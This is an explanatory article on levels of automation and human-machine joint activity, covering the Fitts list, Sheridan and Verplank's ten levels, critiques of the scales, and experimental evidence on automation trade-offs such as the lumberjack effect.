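# Joint activity between people and machines at intermediate levels of automation

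## What are levels of automation, and what lies in the middle of the scale?

Levels of automation are a scale of how much of a task a machine does, from none to all. Engineers and psychologists have used such scales since the late 1970s to describe aircraft, robots, cars and decision software. Most of these systems lie between the two ends, with a machine doing part of the work and a person doing the rest. Researchers disagree about how to design these partly automated systems. Many treat the problem as deciding how much the machine should do. Their critics regard partial automation as joint activity, meaning work that the parties intend to do together and in which what each does depends on the other. They want designers to start from the coordination that such work needs.

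Suppose an engineer on a ship is in charge of a robot arm that has to turn a valve on the seabed. A computer works out a path for the gripper, draws it on the engineer's screen and starts a ten-second countdown. The arm moves when the countdown ends unless the engineer presses a key. The machine does nearly everything, since it finds the possible paths, picks one and carries it out. But the countdown is useful only if the drawing shows what matters, such as a cable lying across the path, and the engineer is looking at the screen.

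### The Fitts list

The scale grew out of function allocation, the older problem of deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. Research on function allocation usually starts from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In it, Fitts and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of the day in 11 statements, all reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then wiping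 it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. Engineers later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and many applied it literally. The list was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions when Older and colleagues collected practitioners' views in 1997. Fitts and co-authors had been more careful, comparing people only with "present-day machines" and warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Their caution was justified, since any laptop is now better than people at long-term storage. They also accepted that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might affect the choice.

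De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a theory of which functions get automated. They think it captures the main regularity, that functions are automated where machines surpass people and that automating them makes no sense otherwise. This may well explain why the list has lasted. But it helps little with the arm on the seabed, where the computer and the engineer both contribute to the same decision, because the list has one column for people and one for machines, with no place for a function they perform together.

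### Ten levels for undersea robots

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and remote arms were clumsy compared with hands. Many undersea jobs differed each time, which ruled out fixed automation. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank conceded that nobody yet had a robot that could do the work alone, or knew how to build one. They proposed levels of automation and supervisory control as two ways to get part of the benefit of such a robot.

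In supervisory control, a person gives tasks to one or more machines, monitors them, and steps in when necessary. The machine runs by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions. One example was a manipulator system under development in the same MIT laboratory. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a short string of commands: grasp, turn half a circle, pull. If the pull met more than a set force, meaning the nut was still on the thread, the program sent the arm back to turn again. The operator could save the string, run it later with a single button, and interrupt it at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. The operator's work shifted from steering the arm to planning, programming and monitoring its actions, diagnosing faults, and intervening.

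The ten levels concern the narrower question of how far the computer goes when a decision comes up and what remains for the person. Most authors now use the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. That list describes only the computer's part, which is paraphrased here in plain words. The person's part, shown on the right, follows from it.

| Level | The computer | The person |
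|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives no help | finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | lays out all the options | chooses and acts |
| 3 | cuts the options down to a few | chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | proposes one option | takes it or leaves it, and acts |
| 5 | carries out its proposal once the person agrees | agrees or refuses |
| 6 | carries out its proposal after a fixed time | can veto it within that time |
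| 7 | acts, then always reports | receives the report |
| 8 | acts, and reports on request | has to ask |
| 9 | acts, and itself determines whether to report | learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | decides and acts alone | has no part |

The seabed arm with its countdown is at level 6. The bottom of the scale has changed since 1978. At the lowest level of the original version, the person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019). That suited a remote arm, which people could move only through a machine.

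### The original table

Sheridan and Verplank's own table was three pages long. It described each level and listed the human's functions in one column and the computer's in another, with arrows showing what one party had to do before the other could continue. The columns used a small set of entries: request options, get options, select action, approve action, start action, and tell.

Johnson and colleagues redrew level 6 in this form, adding the reporting functions of level 8 to show all the elements in one diagram. The person requests options, which the computer gets, and then requests a selection, so the computer selects an action. Once the person approves, the computer starts the action, and afterwards the person may ask what happened and get a report. Getting, selecting and starting are taskwork, the job itself, while requesting, approving and telling are teamwork, the signalling and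 checking needed only when more than one party is doing the job. The short list leaves out almost all the requests and includes approval only as a condition on what the computer does.

Johnson and colleagues point out that even the full table has no function for stopping the computer. Yet at level 6 the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which requires someone to be watching and to have a means of stopping it.

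The short list also dropped the restriction in Sheridan and Verplank's title, which limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". In the original table, level 10 therefore meant that a computer made one decision without help, such as where to put the gripper next, rather than running a whole dive. A dive contains many such steps, and the same arm might be at level 2 when the engineer is choosing which valve to open and at level 7 when it tightens its grip. Later researchers nevertheless applied the numbers to entire robots and missions, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

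The ten-level list is still used. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applies it to programs for exploring data and finds only five of the ten levels. One program proposes merging or splitting sets of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The most automated programs act on their own and then inform the user, which is level 7. The absence of levels 8 to 10 is expected, since the review covers software in which both the person and the program take the initiative, but the review shows how much variety there is at the levels below.

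### Four stages of a task

A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In the same 2000 article, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens address this by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single score.

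Machines can help at each stage of treating an intensive care patient whose blood pressure is falling. A monitor acquires information by recording pressure, pulse and temperature, and sounds an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. A program analyses this information by combining it with laboratory results to estimate the chance that the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program might then help choose an action by listing all the suitable drugs (level 2), recommending a single drug and dose (level 4), or setting a dose that will start in one minute unless a nurse cancels it (level 6). A pump then delivers the drug, or the nurse gives it by hand.

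The stages can vary more or less independently. One hospital might have software make the diagnosis and a doctor choose and give the drug, while another has a doctor make the diagnosis and a machine set and deliver the dose. Nobody can say which hospital is more automated, because there is no common unit for comparing automated diagnosis with automated dosing. The comparison is easier when one system is at least as automated as the other at every stage.

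Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant the model as a guide for designers, and Mackeprang and colleagues describe the procedure for using it. A designer considers possible levels for each stage, studies how they affect the performance of the people involved, weighs reliability, operating cost and safety, and then sets an upper and a lower bound, repeating the steps as necessary. Mackeprang and colleagues adapted this procedure for a tool that labels the content of ideas people submit in brainstorming projects. They compared configurations between fully manual and fully algorithmic labelling because labelling by hand took effort and using an algorithm reduced quality.

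The stages depend on each other even when they are considered separately. The nurse with one minute to cancel a dose is working at the third stage, but has to know what the second-stage analysis was based on. If the pressure sensor has slipped, the diagnosis is wrong and so is the dose, and the nurse may be the only one who can notice.

### The middle of the scale

Intermediate levels are those at which both the person and the machine contribute. Levels 2 to 6 of the ten clearly qualify. Levels 7 to 9 are less clear, because the computer completes the decision step before the person learns of it. They qualify when that step is part of a longer job in which the person can use a report to correct the next step or take over. The lowest level of the 1978 scale is also intermediate, because the computer carries out what the person has decided.

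Designers sought out intermediate levels because an operator can lose track of a task that a machine has taken over completely, and then struggle when the machine fails and the task comes back. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, contrasts intermediate levels with the older habit of giving each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Designers hoped that an operator who stayed involved would keep better situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will follow. For this reason, a designer might choose to automate less than the technology allows.

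Driving automation has its own six-level scale, from the engineering body SAE International. Cars with partial automation are now the most familiar case of intermediate automation. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people, software and machinery, describes such levels as ones where both parties contribute and the balance of authority shifts with the situation and the driver's state, which a fixed division of tasks does not capture.

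Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich took the point further in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (online 2017, print 2018). They argued that every intermediate level is joint activity rather than a set of separable functions, which a designer could divide between the two parties, build separately and expect to fit together. This is a strong claim, because a single intermediate level at which neither party needed anything from the other would refute it.

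Level 6 supports the view of Johnson and colleagues. In an earlier analysis, they listed what a person and a computer need from each other when the person approves an action. The person needs the computer's reasoning for its selection and some indication of how confident to be in it, while the computer needs the person's approval and any constraints on the activity. The engineer on the ship has ten seconds to take in the reasoning and the indication of confidence, and to supply the approval and any constraints.

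The computer can make part of the decision before the engineer begins even at level 2, which looks like a harder case for them because listing options seems like clerical work. The engineer may have no other way of finding out which paths the arm could take, and then cannot choose a path that the computer leaves off the list.

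## What does dividing up the tasks leave out?

A level of automation describes which party does each part of a task, but not what happens to the rest of the work once a machine has taken its share. Many designs are based on the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one step without changing anything else. Critics call this the substitution myth, a term that de Winter and Dodou trace to work by Sarter and colleagues in 1997.

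An engineer who steers the seabed arm by hand keeps track of the cable while steering. When a computer plans the path, the engineer has to get that knowledge from the screen instead. Someone also has to check the computer's path, which is a new job. *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* builds this point into a template for systems engineers, in which whoever moves work from a person to a machine must also add the work of supervising the machine.

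Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, conclude that lists of what people and machines do better cannot improve coordination between them. They think the important effects of automation are changes in kind, because people end up doing different work and have to adapt their skills and routines to it. The lists treat automation as a change in quantity, with the machine doing more and the person less. Dekker and Woods also reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and advise developers to ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of who does what.

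Dividing up the tasks leaves out at least two properties that Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, want designers to build in from the start. Observability lets people see what the machine is doing and will do next. Directability lets them redirect it smoothly when they see a need to. The ten levels measure neither property. For example, an arm that draws its path over a picture of the seabed is easier to follow than one that prints a column of coordinates, but both can be at level 6.

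### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) drew on process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* to ask what remains for the person after a designer has automated as much as possible. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, perhaps with little support.

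Most of what remains for the person is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both are harder for someone who no longer does the ordinary work. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only been watching may have only a novice's skill when something has already gone wrong and they have to take over.

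The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over makes decisions without that preparation.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

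Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concludes that if someone must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. She mentions one study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

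Despite these problems, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response wherever a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, and automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For other plants, she suggested that operators practice on simulators or take manual control for a short period each shift. De Winter and Dodou point out that the Fitts report also urged great caution about relying on people to monitor complex machines and take over from them, and warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill. These warnings appear in the report's text but not in the list that became famous.

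### Six problems with levels

Bainbridge was writing about automation in general. Johnson and colleagues criticise the scale itself and describe six problems with it.

The scale mixes different kinds of functions. For the seabed arm, the step from level 2 to level 3 gives the computer some of the reasoning, because it now discards paths that the engineer would otherwise have considered. The step from level 7 to level 8 changes only whether the computer reports without being asked, and the arm plans, chooses and moves as before. Dividing the task into four stages separates the kinds of taskwork better, but Johnson and colleagues object that it still ignores how the people and machines at those stages depend on each other.

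The order of the levels is also doubtful. A level-2 computer that leaves paths off the engineer's list may influence the outcome more than would be expected from its rank. Starting an action is also not always more important than reporting one. If the gripper has caught on the cable, a prompt report is more useful than the ability to start the next turn.

Ranking machines by autonomy also assumes that autonomy is one thing, but Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to operate without outside help. A Roomba, the household robot that vacuums a room by itself, is highly self-sufficient. Self-directedness is a machine's freedom from outside control. NASA's engineers controlled the Mars rover tightly, so it had little self-directedness, whatever it could do.

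In Johnson and colleagues' redrawn version of level 6, the computer does all of the taskwork, but only when the person asks and approves. They therefore call the machine fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency and not autonomous at all in the sense of self-directedness. The number 6 could lead a reader to think the machine is moderately autonomous, which is wrong in both senses.

Their score of zero for self-directedness depends on the requests and the approval in the redrawn table. With a countdown, the computer goes ahead unless somebody objects, so it has some freedom, and more when the engineer is looking away. The same arm running the same software can therefore go from close control to almost none within a day.

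Autonomy also depends on the task. In the Urban Challenge, a contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA, vehicles had to navigate a course without a driver. A vehicle that could do so was fully autonomous on that course, but might have been far from autonomous on a trip to buy groceries. Some entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They look semi-autonomous, but they would count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough, so a level of autonomy means little until the designer has specified the task and the conditions.

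A fourth complaint is that levels encourage oversimplification, especially treating simultaneous work as a sequence. After the engineer on the ship approves the path and the computer starts the arm, the engineer keeps watching, and the computer has to be ready for a command at any moment while the arm moves. A written sequence of approval followed by movement leaves out this overlap. A designer who thinks only in terms of turns may build a machthat accepts no input until its turn is over.

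Levels of automation also leave out most of teamwork. Johnson and colleagues point to helpful acts that the task doesn't require, such as a colleague mentioning that they are running late or that it has started to rain. The seabed computer could warn that a strong current is slowing the arm, although the arm would reach the valve without the warning. Two arms can both be at level 6 even if only one gives such warnings. Johnson and colleagues believe that this optional support separates great teams from good ones, but they offer this as their own observation, without measurements.

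The last problem is that levels give designers little guidance. Suppose a designer lets the computer find options and then select one without waiting for the person to ask. This might count as more autonomy, but the scale doesn't show whether it is an improvement. Johnson and colleagues learn more by looking at what each party depended on. The person used to see the options before the computer chose among them, and could influence the choice. The change removes both opportunities, so it is harder to see what the machine is doing and to direct it. A designer who has only the levels must build and try both versions to compare them.

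### Working through a veto

At level 6, the engineer can veto any movement by pressing one key. How strong a safeguard this is depends on what happens before and during the ten seconds.

The computer first finds the possible paths and selects one. The engineer may be doing something else at this point, but already needs a rough picture of where the arm, the valve and the cable are, since ten seconds is too short to build one from nothing. The computer then draws the path and starts the clock. The engineer has to notice the drawing, understand it, judge whether the path is safe and, if it isn't, press the key. For the veto to work, these four times must add up to less than the countdown:

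time to notice + time to understand + time to judge + time to press < 10 seconds

Suppose the engineer takes two seconds to look up, five to make sense of the drawing, four to decide and one to press the key. That takes twelve seconds, and by then the arm has been moving for two. Allowing fifteen seconds would be enough for an engineer at the screen, but not for one who has gone to answer a telephone.

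At level 6 the computer proceeds if nobody presses the key, whether the engineer has agreed, is still undecided or has left the room. At level 5 it would wait for a yes, so an absent engineer would hold up the work. Because a level-6 computer proceeds without an answer, it needs information about the person, just as the person needs information about it. Johnson and colleagues include the supervisor's status and preferences among the things such a computer needs from a person. The table combines entries from their analysis with others that follow from the seabed example.

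| By when | What the engineer must know | What the machine needs to know about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the countdown | where the arm, valve and cable are, and that a decision is coming | whether the engineer is present and free, and any limits or preferences for the job |
| As it starts | that the clock is running, and for how long | which signal will reach the engineer |
| Early enough to judge | the chosen path, the alternatives, the reasons for the choice and how confident to be in it | how much the engineer can take in before time runs out |
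| Before it ends | what the arm will do after a veto | whether silence means agreement |
| While the arm moves | how far it has got, and how to stop it | whether the engineer wants it to stop |

Few machines have all the information in the right-hand column. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design* (2010), observe that flight automation shares responsibility with the crew while being completely unaware of them. They add that support requires matching abilities on both sides. A person can help a robot navigate, for example, only if the robot's navigation program accepts outside guidance.

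The bottom row of the table concerns stopping, the function missing from the diagram that Johnson and colleagues adapted. A veto can only prevent an action, so an engineer who sees the cable in the eleventh second, after the action has begun, needs a stop command to interrupt it. The nut-removing arm in the MIT laboratory did have a stop button, but a designer working from the diagram alone could miss the need for one. The designer would also have to work out what happens when the arm stops, since halting with the gripper half closed around a valve may be worse than finishing the turn.

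A person with enough time and a working stop button still has to decide whether to press it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), note that the list of levels doesn't specify how to decide when to step in, how far to go, or when to back off. They studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers intervened only in exceptional cases. Four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher learned the proposed rules, then worked through imaginary incidents together using a still picture of a radar screen.

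In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and its altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, with two streams of traffic about to cross. Nobody could tell how high it was or where it would land. One controller proposed controlling all the incoming aircraft, but another objected that this would be "a mad scramble". Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance would have flooded the controllers with messages. The controllers considered directing only the aircraft in front, but could not be sure what those behind would do. A general warning seemed pointless when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group reached no agreement and finally left the matter to the pilots.

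Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify the disruption and has to restrict many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which are in danger. Waiting gives the controller better evidence but less time to act on it, and the controller then has to take detailed control of a few aircraft in a worsening situation. Sessions with turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure showed the same connection between when to intervene and how. A discussion among six people about an imaginary airspace cannot show how often real controllers would fail. But the group found no good moment to act, even though the researchers set no time limit, which should have made the problem easier.

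With a countdown, the engineer no longer chooses when to intervene, but the dilemma remains. A short countdown means judging on little evidence, and a long one delays every harmless movement. Experience may not help much because, as Dekker and Woods point out, a controller who intervenes early never learns whether the intervention was necessary. Likewise, an engineer who cancels a path never finds out whether the arm would have hit the cable.

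Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on a similar problem at the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands. Supervisors of new automatic controls there could see little of what the process was doing. They didn't know how their own actions would combine with the corrections the controls were already making, and they often let faults get worse.

Dekker and Woods argue that adding an alarm that sounds when some measurement crosses a limit only moves the decision about timing into the machine, where the limit is typically too early or too late. The machine handles the problem alone until the alarm sounds and the person then takes over, so the two never work on it together. Dekker and Woods would instead have the machine report continuously on how much effort it needs to keep things on target, so that a supervisor could ask about a difficulty while it was still small. The seabed computer could show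 that it was pushing harder against the current with each turn, long before the arm reached its limit.

### Were the levels meant as a design method?

Defenders of the levels can reply that the levels only describe a designer's options and should not be faulted for leaving the choice open. Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people took the published levels supports this reply, as does the table's original title, which limited it to one decision. Sheridan and Verplank also did not believe in simple substitution, since they predicted that better computers would replace some human functions but put greater demands on others, increasing the need for good interaction.

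This is a good defence of the 1978 report, and it answers the complaint about applying a level to a whole mission, since later researchers did that. It works less well for *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far, and so claimed to guide design. In the same abstract, they warn that automation changes human activity and "can impose new coordination demands on the human operator", so they did not accept the substitution myth. They expected designers to discover such demands by studying how people perform at each level. Johnson and colleagues agree that performance matters, but reply that the levels then only label the designs under study.

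Sheridan later conceded more, arguing in a comment that appears in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems would remain mostly experience, art, and trial and error. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning have a similar doubt. They regard complex systems as essentially unpredictable and would rather draw design principles from observation than deduce from a model how people will perform. If they and Sheridan are right, the critics are correct that levels offer little guidance, but the critics' own methods may not predict much either.

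The critics go too far when they tell developers to stop asking who does what. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* points out that somebody has to divide the work whenever complete automation is out of reach. Gavan Lintern, whom de Winter and Dodou cite, thinks engineers won't take seriously anyone who abandons the question. De Winter and Dodou add that theories about people and machines complementing each other are hard to prove wrong and don't tell a designer whether to automate a given function. Even Johnson and colleagues' analysis of level 6 has separate columns for what the human and the computer do, with the dependencies set out beside them. A programmer on the seabed project still has to write code that either moves the arm when the countdown ends or waits for a yes. The critics argue that nobody can make this choice well until someone has asked what the engineer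 will be able to see, and how quickly.

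## Do levels of automation predict performance or help designers?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens expected designers to choose levels partly by studying how people perform at each one. Since about 1990, researchers have run a modest number of experiments comparing two or more amounts of automation on the same task, but the results conflict. In some, people with more automation did better while it worked but worse once it failed. In others, there was no such trade-off, or people did best with a moderate amount.

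In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 of these experiments from several fields, including aviation and process control. Their analysis is the strongest evidence that levels predict performance.

### How the 18 experiments were ranked

Onnasch and colleagues combined levels with the four stages of a task into a single "degree of automation" so they could compare very different machines. One system has a higher degree than another if it has a higher level within a stage or automates a later stage, all else being equal. An arm that moves after a countdown therefore has a higher degree than one that only suggests a path. None of the 18 experiments had the problem of the two hospitals, where each system is more automated than the other at a different stage.

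Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, giving manual work a rank of 0. They then ranked the same conditions by each outcome, such as performance or workload. Two conditions tied unless the original researchers had found a statistically significant difference between them.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions and checks whether the more automated one also ranks higher on the outcome:

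tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on outcome)

A tau of +1 means that the outcome rises with every step of automation, −1 that it falls with every step, and 0 that there is no consistent direction. Suppose a laboratory tests three versions of the seabed arm, each more automated than the last. If operators turn the valve faster with each step up, the more automated version is faster in all three pairs and tau is 1. If only the most automated version is faster and the other two tie, the more automated version is faster in two of the pairs and tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau measures the direction of an effect and not its size, so it would be 0.82 whether the best version saved a second or an hour.

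Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Performance on a second task, while the automation works | 8 | +.291 | .042 |
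| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The result for routine performance is solid. Only one of the 16 experiments found the opposite, and three found no relationship. The other results are less certain. The correlation for workload just misses the usual significance threshold of .05 and the one for situation awareness barely meets it, although a one-sided test makes the threshold easier to reach. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two. Because manual work counts as rank 0, part of each correlation may come from having any automation at all rather than from having more of it.

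### The lumberjack trade-off

According to *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021), automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails, and both effects grow with the amount of automation. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect. When a machine takes over some of a person's work, the person can attend to other things and so loses track of what the machine is doing. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues consider software that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. They would expect surgeons to work faster and more accurately with a more automated version, but to perform worse when it makes an error.

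Onnasch and colleagues also concluded that the trade-off becomes severe when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. When they averaged only the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a failure. They suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation in a way that helps them take over.

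The −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. The boundary is plausible and fits Bainbridge's account of operators who lose their feel for a process, but two experiments from one group can't establish it.

Even if the pattern holds everywhere, a designer still needs to know how large the gains and losses are. More automation pays off on average when

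chance that it works × gain when it works > chance that it fails × extra loss when it fails

Suppose a more automated arm saves five seconds on each turn of a valve but fails once in 1,000 turns. It saves 4,995 seconds over the 999 successful turns, so it is worth having if the one failure takes up less than about 83 minutes more than it would have with the simpler arm. It might not be worth having if the failure could tear a cable. A designer can't get any of these numbers from the taus.

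### What happens in the middle?

The case for intermediate levels relies heavily on a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on more automation had lower situation awareness before the failure and took longer to decide on their own after it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that a medium level, which keeps people actively involved, could preserve much of automation's benefit while limiting these harms.

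Later results were less consistent. In the 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber, situation awareness and workload both tended to rise with the level of automation, whereas in the lumberjack pattern both fall. Performance after a failure hardly changed with the level.

Onnasch and colleagues doubt that "medium is best" works as a rule. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without added risk, since each increase seemed to add some. Instead, they advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when a failure would be serious. For the seabed arm, this might mean that a computer locates the valve and the cable and marks them on the screen, and the engineer picks the path.

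This advice fits badly with the ten-level list, because nearly all of the levels are on the choice side of the boundary between analysis and choice. Someone who follows the advice would therefore be wary of many of the middle levels.

### Students and professionals

Most of the 18 experiments used students, who had learned a simplified task shortly beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), object that such results may not apply to a control room or a cockpit. Only four of the experiments used anyone else, and these show little of the pattern:

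| Experiment | Participants | Result as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | military personnel new to the task | worse routine performance, no change in awareness |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | active-duty military personnel | no change in routine performance or awareness |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | air traffic controllers | no change on any of the six measures |
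| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | airline pilots | better routine performance, the only measure |

The table is better grounds for caution about the effect than for concluding that it is absent. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Only Metzger and Parasuraman measured how people performed after the automation failed. Their 20 controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .14).

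*Novices as models of expert operators* reports that students can stand in for experts when the aim is to find safety concerns about workload. The paper comes from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) programme that ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. The conclusion is limited because taking over from a failed machine draws on years of knowledge about how a plant behaves, and students don't have that knowledge, so they can't lose it.

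### Four studies in nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning came to their doubts through work in their own field. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) re-examines four nuclear power plant simulator studies conducted between 1998 and 2009.

One of them showed how hard it is to assign a level to real work. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification from simulator records of how often and how long the controllers, protection systems and automatic programs were active, and how often operators had replaced them with manual control. None of the many formulas they tried matched the experts' classification, and they found that they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios.

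In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators supported it when something failed. The researchers expected crews to lose track of the plant. They searched the performance data, video and interviews for signs of this and found 17 suspicious episodes. After experts examined these episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

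The remaining two were controlled experiments on computerised procedures, software that guides operators through the steps of a task and can carry out some of them. In one, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures when nothing had failed, but the degree of automation made no difference to awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the software.

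Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) present the last experiment as a direct test of the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant and its control room in detail. Each crew went through four scenarios, one with manual procedures and three with increasing degrees of automation.

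A scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, in which 16 small pilot valves opened and closed over about half an hour. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure software could not continue to its next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. Another fault elsewhere in the plant then activated the relief system again. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve once more.

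According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have handled the stuck valve worse and had lower situation awareness and less workload. But automation had no reliable effect on response times, task performance or workload, and measured situation awareness went up.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied that the experiment could not refute the lumberjack effect. Their main objection is that the failure was in a valve rather than in the automation. The procedure software never gave wrong advice or disappeared without warning, and good software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The objection is largely right. The software did become unable to continue, which is a loss of function from the crew's point of view, and operators of automated plants do have to deal with equipment faults. But Onnasch and colleagues tested a prediction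 about people who had to resume a task after the automation broke down, and these crews were in a different position.

The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between it and performance when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged this in 2020, although their 2018 table had listed the experiment as showing no effect on routine performance.

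The measure of situation awareness is also weak. After each scenario, the operators rated how important certain plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence against the lumberjack effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning can fairly complain of a double standard, because Onnasch and colleagues counted errors, such as following bad advice, as indirect signs of lost awareness.

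The operators' opinions support Wickens and colleagues. With more automation, the crews reported more trouble cooperating with the procedure software and more difficulty keeping track of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning give these reports little weight because performance didn't suffer and because people may dislike unfamiliar software. They could be right, but licensed operators who say they are losing track may be noticing a problem that response times don't capture, and designers should investigate it.

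Wickens and colleagues also worried that eight crews were too few to detect a real decline. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this criticism better, by reanalysing the data with two further scenarios from the same series, which raised the chance of detecting the effect they were looking for to 94 percent. They still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they kept their sceptical conclusion and again cautioned designers about the lack of evidence from complex work.

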